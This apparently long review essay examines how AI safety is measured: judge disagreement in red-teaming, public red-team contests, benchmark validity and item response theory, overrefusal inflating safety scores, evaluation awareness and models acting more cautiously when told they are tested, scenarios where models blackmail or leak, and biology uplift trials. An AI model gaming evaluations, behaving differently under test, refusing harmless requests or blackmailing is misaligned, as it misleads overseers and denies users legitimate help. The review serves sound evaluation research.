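The judge can also make two equally safe models appear to differ. Suppose half of each model's answers are harmful and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. For the first model, it catches 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured success rate is (76% + 16%)/2 = 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60%. The judge's errors account for the entire 14-point gap. A similar problem occurred in an earlier study, where two automated judges often mistook a harmless behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that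 mistake with other models.

Also, not every request labeled "harmful" is harmful. The 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten requests about political activity were supposed to break OpenAI's rules, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of them would clearly do so.

None of this undermines red-teaming that only sets out to show that a failure is possible, which doesn't require a success rate.

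### How far judges agree

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how much attack success rates depend on the judge scoring the answers. They reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which only five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. They then used eight automated judges from that literature to score the same answers from two older Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For one kind of attack, success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model.

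A human annotator found little difference between the models, at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The classifier from the HarmBench benchmark gave 4.4% and 1.9%, making Llama 3 look safer, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, making it look more dangerous. Only the gap found by OpenAI's tool remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

The disagreement is partly over what counts as harm and partly plain error. HarmBench's classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful answers, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's tool flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the annotator considered harmless, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Even with a single judge, the success rate depends on the cutoff. When a judge rated answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%,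 and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

All eight judges agreed on 928 of 1,040 answers, 918 of which they considered unsuccessful attacks. The 112 answers they disagreed about included 39 of the 48 successes the annotator had identified. The judges did agree on which attack was more effective when the difference was large. All eight rated a second attack as more effective than the first, by between 58 and 91 percentage points.

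The annotator was one of the study's own authors, working alone, so these labels are a reference point that may contain errors. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found closer agreement between four automated judges and human raters on about 100 answers. The judges' scores on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.74 to 0.94, compared with 0.21 to 0.81 in the study by Wan and colleagues. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlation between AI judges' verdicts on the same samples. Researchers therefore need to check a judge against human labels from the same exercise in which they use it.

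### Public exercises

Government bodies have run several large red-teaming exercises, and outsiders can scrutinise their published results more easily than a company's private tests. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues) describes a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Five organisations submitted seven applications for everyday tasks, and NIST tested them with fixed prompts, red-teaming and ordinary use. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the red-teaming part. For example, they tried to make a television guide reveal spoilers, which were a harmless stand-in for confidential information.

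The full report, from NIST (2025), gives example risk scores out of 10 for three applications, based on how valid and reliable their answers were. For the travel planner, red-teaming gave the highest score, at 2.88, compared with 2.36 for ordinary use and 0.72 for fixed prompts. For the television guide, ordinary use gave the highest score. For the meal planner, a handful of fixed prompts did, at 6.30, compared with 3.39 for red-teaming. The scores combine different questions for each type of test, so they can't establish which type is best, but they give a reason not to assume that adversarial testers will always find the worst behaviour. Annotators also struggled to tell whether an application had broken its rules, and answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 judgements (15%).

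The top scorers in the pilot could advance to a second exercise, at a security conference in October 2024, where two teams tested products from four developers. Comparing the teams' results could have shown whether separate teams find the same problems, but Kennedy and colleagues give no figures on overlap. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says that about 40 researchers took part and found 139 new ways to make the systems fail, but that the government never published the results.

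In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran an exercise on cultural bias. Over 350 participants from nine countries tested four language models in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* recommends setting the threshold for "harmful" in line with each country's expectations. That is sensible for finding local problems, but the same answer could then count as a failure in one country and not in another. IMDA's next exercise tested for data leaks from AI applications instead, according to its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), so the two rounds can't show whether models improved.

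The largest of these events was a month-long public contest run in 2025 by Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes against 22 models, a success rate of 3.4%. Participants tried to elicit 44 harmful behaviours, so there were at most 968 combinations of model and behaviour. Most of the successes must therefore have repeated a failure that someone had already demonstrated, though perhaps by a different method. The contest offered cash prizes and drew many attempts, so it is good evidence that the models could fail. We can infer little from the 3.4% rate about how often they would fail under other conditions.

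### Reports from practice

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's own red team, which had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. In one case, the team found an outdated component in a video-processing application that could have let an attacker reach internal systems. This was a well-understood flaw, and the application's developers fixed it by updating the component and cutting off its network access.

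The paper also argues that red-teaming can uncover new kinds of harm, whereas benchmarks measure harms people have already thought of. Automation helped Microsoft's testers test more widely, but AI judges were less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, so the team brought in experts. Microsoft repeatedly tested and repaired its Phi-3 language models.

The paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues is similar to a case report in medicine and has the same weaknesses. The red team chose which cases to present, and it works for the company whose products it tested. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not estimate how many problems the team missed or compare these products with similar ones that were not red-teamed. They also give no figures on incidents after the fixes.

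Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, the best-known criticism of the practice. They found no agreement on what red-teaming was, who should do it or what the results should lead to. Crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes per task tended to stick to risks where harmful answers were easy to get, while some expert exercises lasted six or seven months. All six exercises found problems, but none led a company to withhold its model, and companies disclosed so little about their fixes that outsiders often couldn't tell whether the fixes had worked. The researchers conclude that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

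The same paper concedes that in all six cases red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods "seemed to miss". This is probably the best argument for the practice. The evidence comes from a handful of publicly reported exercises, mostly by companies describing their own work, and nobody tested the alternatives under matched conditions. But the critics had little reason to overstate red-teaming's value. They mainly objected to how much reassurance companies and regulators draw from it, and a method can find serious problems and still be a poor basis for reassurance.

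None of these studies compares later harm from red-teamed models with harm from models that weren't red-teamed, and no such comparison seems to exist. Making one from existing records would be hard, because developers red-team nearly all frontier models to some extent. They probably also spend longest testing the models that worry them most, so a simple comparison could make red-teaming look harmful. The share of problems that a typical red team misses is also unknown, because organisers rarely plant known flaws for testers to find.

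## Whether safety benchmarks measure what they claim

In a benchmark, every model answers the same questions and is scored the same way, so the results are easier to compare than those of two red teams. But someone still has to interpret the score to make a claim about safety. Anthropic explains in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

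### From a score to a claim

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) divides the inference from benchmark results into data, a claim and a warrant, which is the reason for thinking the data support the claim. For a refusal benchmark, the data are a record of which harmful requests each model refused, and the claim is that a model with a higher score refuses such requests more consistently. The warrant is that a single tendency to refuse drives all the answers. If several tendencies drive them, the score combines them, and two models with the same score may behave quite differently. A claim about safety in everyday use needs further warrants, such as that the questions resemble what people ask and that the model behaves the same way outside the test.

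Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. This limits how much reassurance a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation can give. If a model breaks into a test computer, it has that ability, but a model that fails may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it a poor prompt or the wrong tools. *Declare and Justify* (2024), by the same researchers, lists the assumptions behind such tests. Developers assume that they have thought of the serious threats, that the test task is a good proxy for the dangerous one, and that they have drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions well, and want regulators to require developers to try to justify them.

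Most benchmark papers provide only part of the justification needed to show that their benchmarks measure what they claim. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They started with 46,114 papers, filtered them using keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts read those that remained.

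Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all papers had a widely accepted definition. "Harmlessness" is one of the contested concepts. The reviewers found some evidence of construct validity in 53.4% of papers, by a generous standard that counted authors' suggestions that their design better captured what users wanted. Only 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

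These figures describe language-model benchmarks in general, and only 8.1% of the papers were about alignment. The review also left out tests that companies publish without peer review, which probably include many of those in frontier model cards. When second reviewers coded 46 of the papers, agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance. A benchmark may work well even if its authors never defended its validity.

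### What the answers have in common

Item response theory, a statistical method from psychological testing, can help show what a benchmark measures. A raw score counts every question equally. Item response theory instead estimates an ability for each model and two properties for each question. In a safety test, a model's ability, θ, is its tendency to give the safe answer. A question's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. On a difficult question, as *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) explains, even relatively safe models tend to fail. A question's discrimination, a, is how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. The chance of passing is

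P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Suppose one model's ability is one unit above a question's difficulty and another's is one unit below. If the question's discrimination is 1, the models' chances of passing are 73% and 27%. If it is 3, the chances are 95% and 5%, so the answers are much better evidence of which model is safer. A question that nearly every model passes is almost useless for comparing them.

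*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, which published the study in August. The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for a smaller number of factors that could explain the results of the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three 77%.

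| Factor | Benchmarks | How the study scored the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language model as judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Specialised scoring models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Search for set phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model scores well by answering them. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A company could therefore raise its model's average safety score by making it refuse more requests, harmful or not.

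Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench are meant to test whether models refuse harmful requests, but neither belongs to the refusal factor. The scoring may be partly responsible, because the three factors coincide exactly with three kinds of scoring. A search for set phrases could make similar mistakes on AdvBench and on a health benchmark, so their scores would correlate even if the benchmarks measured different things. Eight benchmarks are too few to determine whether this happened. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat the factor names as descriptions rather than validated traits, and they couldn't cleanly decide between two factors and three.

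Even a single benchmark can mix several traits. Stewart and colleagues examined the answers of 81 models to 398 HarmBench questions. Three separate scales, for direct requests, requests within longer scenarios and requests for copyrighted text, predicted held-out answers more accurately than any single scale. The prediction error (log-loss) was 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best single scale. About a quarter of the questions ask for copyrighted text, so a model could improve its score considerably by refusing to reproduce books, which has little to do with weapons or cybercrime. Three other refusal datasets on the same leaderboard couldn't distinguish between the models because nearly every model passed nearly every question.

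### Ten questions instead of hundreds

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that a few well-chosen questions can replace many. In an adaptive test, a program picks each question based on the model's answers so far, favouring those the model has about a 50% chance of passing. About ten such questions were enough to reproduce models' rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, and to estimate the full scores with 18% to 34% less error than ten random questions. The advantage shrank as tests grew longer, and by 50 questions random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

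Short tests are useful for checking a model repeatedly during training or after small updates. But they mainly show where a model stands relative to others, and ranking models takes far less evidence than ruling out rare failures. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, ten independent clean answers rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

If ten questions can reproduce a benchmark's score, most of the other questions were redundant, but as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out, that doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment. Model abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, so the two benchmarks measure much the same thing, but the study had no data on harm from any of the 192 models. Scores on two benchmarks can correlate because the benchmarks use similar prompts or because developers trained their models on similar examples. They can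 also correlate perfectly when both benchmarks overstate safety by the same amount. To find out whether a benchmark predicts harm, researchers need to compare its scores with an outcome from outside the benchmark, such as the laboratory performance that some biology trials measure.

Disagreement between benchmarks is hard to interpret too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. This may be because some of the benchmarks are bad, or because their creators meant different things by a word like "bias". In some cases, benchmarks with a similar design agreed more than benchmarks about the same concept, which makes it more plausible that scoring shaped the three factors above.

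### Safety or general capability?

A safety score can also rise because a model is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this problem in *Safetywashing*. They combined 26 chat models' results on a set of capability benchmarks into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation in those results, and then checked how closely various safety benchmarks correlated with it.

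Scores on two tests of "alignment" correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which scores conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that a company could train a bigger model and present the higher score as progress on safety.

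A safety benchmark whose scores correlate strongly with general capability may still be useful, since more capable models may really make fewer dangerous mistakes. But a company needs further evidence before crediting a better score to its safety work. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because random scores would have one too.

Later studies found that the link between safety and capability varies widely. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models acting as agents are inclined to behave dangerously, found a correlation of only about 0.10. It measured capability by Arena rating, which Ren and colleagues had examined as a measure of alignment.

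In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions. Its correlation with MMLU, a general knowledge test, depended on the metric. The correlation was 0.71 when the score gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when it counted just the safe records that models correctly recognised. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak information, more capable models tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44).

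R-Judge's headline metric, F1, is flawed because it can reward a program that can't tell safe records from unsafe ones. F1 combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69, which is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models with valid results.

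Small samples can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising safe records on R-Judge and avoiding harmful tasks on the AgentHarm benchmark among their first seven models, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a desktop computer, had the best AgentHarm score of those 18 models, although it was among the weakest on a test of graduate-level science. AgentHarm's main score depends on how much of each harmful task a model completes, not on whether it refuses. A model can therefore look safe partly because it is bad at the tasks, and that protection would disappear if someone helped it do better.

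### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, for example by giving it better prompts and tools, letting it reason before answering, or keeping the best of several attempts. If testers do this badly, a dangerous model may look harmless. An older post on the forum LessWrong, *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, quotes Anthropic's admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic believed the resulting gap was small. The post argues that testers should also train the model on similar tasks first, as machine-learning researchers have long done to find the most a general model can do on a specific task.

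In Angell and colleagues' experiment, repetition alone got a small model to give harmful answers to most requests, though this measures the model's willingness more than its skill. There appear to be few published figures on how much the dangerous-capability scores of current frontier models rise with better elicitation. A company would need such figures before treating a low score as reassuring.

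Simple formatting problems can also hide what a model would do. On one benchmark that Wang and colleagues ran, the share of usable answers ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models. The official calculation ignored unusable answers, so the score for the model at 38.7% excluded most of its answers.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness can make test results a poor guide to behaviour in use. GPT-5.2 identified nearly all the traditional test material in Williams and colleagues' study, but the researchers had asked it to, and recognising a test doesn't prove that a model changes its behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes among the limitations of its assessment the possibilities that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes and that its models have stronger hidden capabilities.

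Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how far deliberate caution could distort a score. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then gave them HarmBench's direct requests. When the instruction applied to every question, estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69 units. For a question with a discrimination of 1, that would raise the chance of a safe answer from 50% to about 84%. The models were following instructions, so the experiment can't show how often models do this unprompted.

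The researchers then tried to detect the change. They checked for improbable patterns, such as a model failing easy questions while passing hard ones. This caught at least 80% of cases where models were cautious on only some questions, but just 35% of cases where they were cautious throughout. Adding a comparison with the model's past ability raised detection to 94–97%.

That comparison only works if the past results were genuine. The pattern check also flags 10% of ordinary models by design, so if one model in a hundred behaved this way, more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test models trained to evade detection, which would probably be harder to catch.

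### Anthropic's advice on building evaluations

In November 2026, Anthropic published recommendations for designing, running and reporting safety evaluations, which it distinguishes from capability tests. A safety evaluation measures a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, including harm the user didn't intend, such as from a wrong answer about a drug dose. Anthropic says the recommendations come from its own experience, so they are closer to expert advice than to experimental findings. But its warning that evaluations are easy to game, as with the program that always answers "unsafe", rests on published research.

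In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a separate and more specific guide for researchers, Anthropic asks them to define exactly what they are measuring and to count needless refusals as failures alongside harmful answers. The item response study is good evidence for counting both, since the models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The evidence for precise definitions is more indirect. Bean and colleagues showed that contested definitions are common, but nobody appears to have tested whether benchmarks with better definitions predict harm better.

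## Randomised trials of whether AI helps novices do dangerous work

Much of the testing for biological risk consists of asking models questions. One benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. A company that treats such a score as a warning assumes that the model could help an untrained person do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Uplift trials test that assumption, usually by comparing volunteers who have a model with others who have only the internet.

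These trials come closest to validating biological capability evaluations, because they measure an outcome outside the benchmark. That outcome is still a surrogate for real misuse, since the volunteers do harmless tasks, don't want to hurt anyone, and usually get their equipment from the organisers. But the trials do measure how people use a model's advice, which we could only guess from a benchmark score.

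Researchers often report uplift as the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift. If nobody succeeds without AI and someone succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes the highest level of scrutiny for any model with that result. But a ratio doesn't show the starting success rate. A rise from 1% to 4% and a rise from 20% to 80% both give a ratio of 4.

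### Early trials

The first trials tested planning on paper. In 2024 the research organisation RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. The trial could easily have missed a real effect because it had so few teams, and its models dated from summer 2023.

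OpenAI's 2024 trial was larger, with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

In 2025 Anthropic ran trials in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Gupta and colleagues report uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic cited its results when it tightened protections for Opus 4. But Zhang, Knight and colleagues note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that earlier uplift studies had samples as small as 8 to 10 people. In a sample that small, one unusually able participant can noticeably change the ratio.

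A novice with a good plan may still fail to carry out the experiment. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience on a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. A final chemical check confirmed the product for three people with AI and two without.

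If AI made no difference and four of the ten people were going to finish anyway, random assignment would put at least three of those four in the AI group about 26% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with both uplift and no uplift. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably raised success in both groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot to test whether such measurements are feasible.

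### The Active Site trial

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The non-profit Active Site ran it, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

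Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks, which together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how, and gave them unlimited attempts.

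The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before the statistician assigned them to groups. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group, and only four of its members reported occasional use. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

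Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure in advance, which was completion of all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

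Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with anything from AI cutting success by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

The cell culture result is the best evidence of uplift on a single task. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. But the difference was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly every session. The random assignment could have affected attendance, so comparing only regular attenders loses some of randomisation's protection against bias. Cell culture was also one of several outcomes, any of which might have stood out by chance.

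Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It accounted for differences in participants' skill and used each task's result to refine the estimates for the others. They estimated the ratio for a typical task at about 1.4, with a 95% probability that the true value was between 0.74 and 2.62, and a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered beforehand.

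They also broke the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of the steps, all but the last step of molecular cloning. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons would be, because anyone who completes a late step must have completed the ones before it. In a separate analysis of how far people progressed, the estimated probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

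Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", and signs of a modest one. That seems right if "large" means more than about two and a half times.

### What the trial could have missed

The trial had too few successes to detect effects reliably. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a ratio of about 2.1. Their interval extends past that ratio, so the trial couldn't rule out the relative effect it was designed to find. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from about 6.6% to 12.3%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

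Forecasters made a similar mistake. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues quote forecast success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The actual rate with AI was far below 27%, so the forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI. They may still have been right that AI roughly doubles the success rate.

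The experts had also underestimated what novices can do without AI. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which the experts had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, the skills people usually pick up from a mentor at the bench.

Some features of the trial made the work easier than a real attempt to build a virus. Participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project, and parts of the cloning were simplified. Other features probably made AI less useful than it could have been. Participants could work on the tasks only during sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify problems. People who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful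 than any single model.

The Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up, helped fund the study. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The advance registration and blinded judging also make it hard for a funder to influence the main result.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, found much more uplift in work done entirely on a computer. Their novices answered questions or wrote code for eight sets of biology tasks, either with a choice of leading models or with the internet alone. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with AI, or roughly three and a half times. The paper's headline result is that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, which is how the paper describes its confidence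 interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

The AI group did better than the internet group on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology exercise, where the internet group scored slightly higher. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that exercise, so participants didn't need to search for it. On the VCT, the AI group scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for the internet group and 22.2% for experts working without AI.

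The study was much weaker as an experiment than Active Site's. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, so six of the eight comparisons depend on them. They alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, which balances out differences in ability but isn't random assignment. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds, did the coding and longer tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomised these. Some participants had experience testing language models, which most novices lack. The comparison with experts is also loose, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

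None of this is likely to explain away a gain of that size. Such a gain is also to be expected, because if a model can answer a benchmark question by itself, a novice can copy the answer. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends a third condition, the model working alone, to show when people are only passing on its answers. Zhang and colleagues did record the models' own scores, and on most of the benchmarks the best model working alone beat the novices who had AI. On a molecular biology test, novices using the models scored 25.3%, about half the 49.2% that the models scored alone.

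The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a similar gain in writing protocols. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus with AI as with the internet. The report also says that novices with AI have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. Those successes can't show uplift without a comparison group, because novices sometimes succeed without AI, as 42 did at cell culture in the Active Site trial.

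### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The laboratory and computer results measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. A natural explanation is that the models gave good advice but the novices lacked the manual skill to follow it. If so, better models might not change the laboratory results much.

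A reanalysis published in November 2026 found that the models' advice was often bad. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the Active Site participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on molecular cloning, which began with a purely computational step in which participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and choose a method of joining them.

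In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Of those 56, 12 produced the correct result. This suggested a success rate of about 21% for the physical work, which made lack of skill look like the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted again, based on each person's last attempt. Twenty-seven of the 60 had used the wrong pieces, and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 had a combination that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, nearly double the original rate.

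If all 60 had chosen the right materials and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 people would have completed the cloning task instead of 12, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose badly might have failed anyway. Completing the core tasks also required producing the virus, which few people managed.

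In the original paper, Hong and colleagues had already reported that models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials for this task. AI users made their first requests sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made. The older models also did much worse than the newer ones with badly written prompts, which novices are likely to write. This is good evidence that some of the obstacles from 2025 have gone. But no new group of novices worked in a laboratory with the newer models, so it doesn't measure uplift. The recount also covers only the AI group, so it doesn't show how many people in the internet group failed for the same reason.

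SecureBio has a stake in the question because it helped create the VCT and run the computer-based study. It also argues more broadly that inexperience is poor protection. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The cell culture result partly supports this claim, since so many novices learned that skill from the internet within weeks. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, which is evidence that the whole sequence was still hard.

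### What the trials imply for benchmarks

Benchmark scores for mid-2025 models poorly predicted what novices achieved with them in the laboratory. Models that outperformed most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) did not detectably help novices complete all the core tasks, though they may have raised success on a typical task by 40%. The models also often failed to help with choosing DNA on a computer, so the difficulty of physical work doesn't explain the whole gap.

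Hong and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both studies. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language and include the information needed to answer them. A novice may leave out something essential, fail to notice a wrong answer, or not know what to ask next. Benchmark scores may therefore better reflect what a model can do for an expert, who needs less help.

Benchmarks could also understate the danger. Most give the model one attempt at each question, while a real user can spend hours asking follow-up questions and comparing several models. Zhang and colleagues found one apparent case of this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found questions from that benchmark posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it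 early.

One trial can't show how well a benchmark predicts uplift in general. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes fitting an equation that predicts the uplift ratio from a model's scores on several benchmarks, then reserving human trials for spot checks and for models with a worrying forecast. To fit even a simple version, researchers would need uplift results for models with a range of scores. The Active Site trial supplies only one result because its participants could switch freely between models. Other trials can't readily supply the rest because they used different tasks and measures.

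A low benchmark score may still be reassuring, because a model that can't answer basic questions about a procedure probably can't guide a novice through it. METR notes that companies used to rely on this argument, but leading models now beat experts on most of these biology benchmarks. A high score doesn't show how much a model would help a novice, which is what the trials were meant to measure.

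### How quickly the results age

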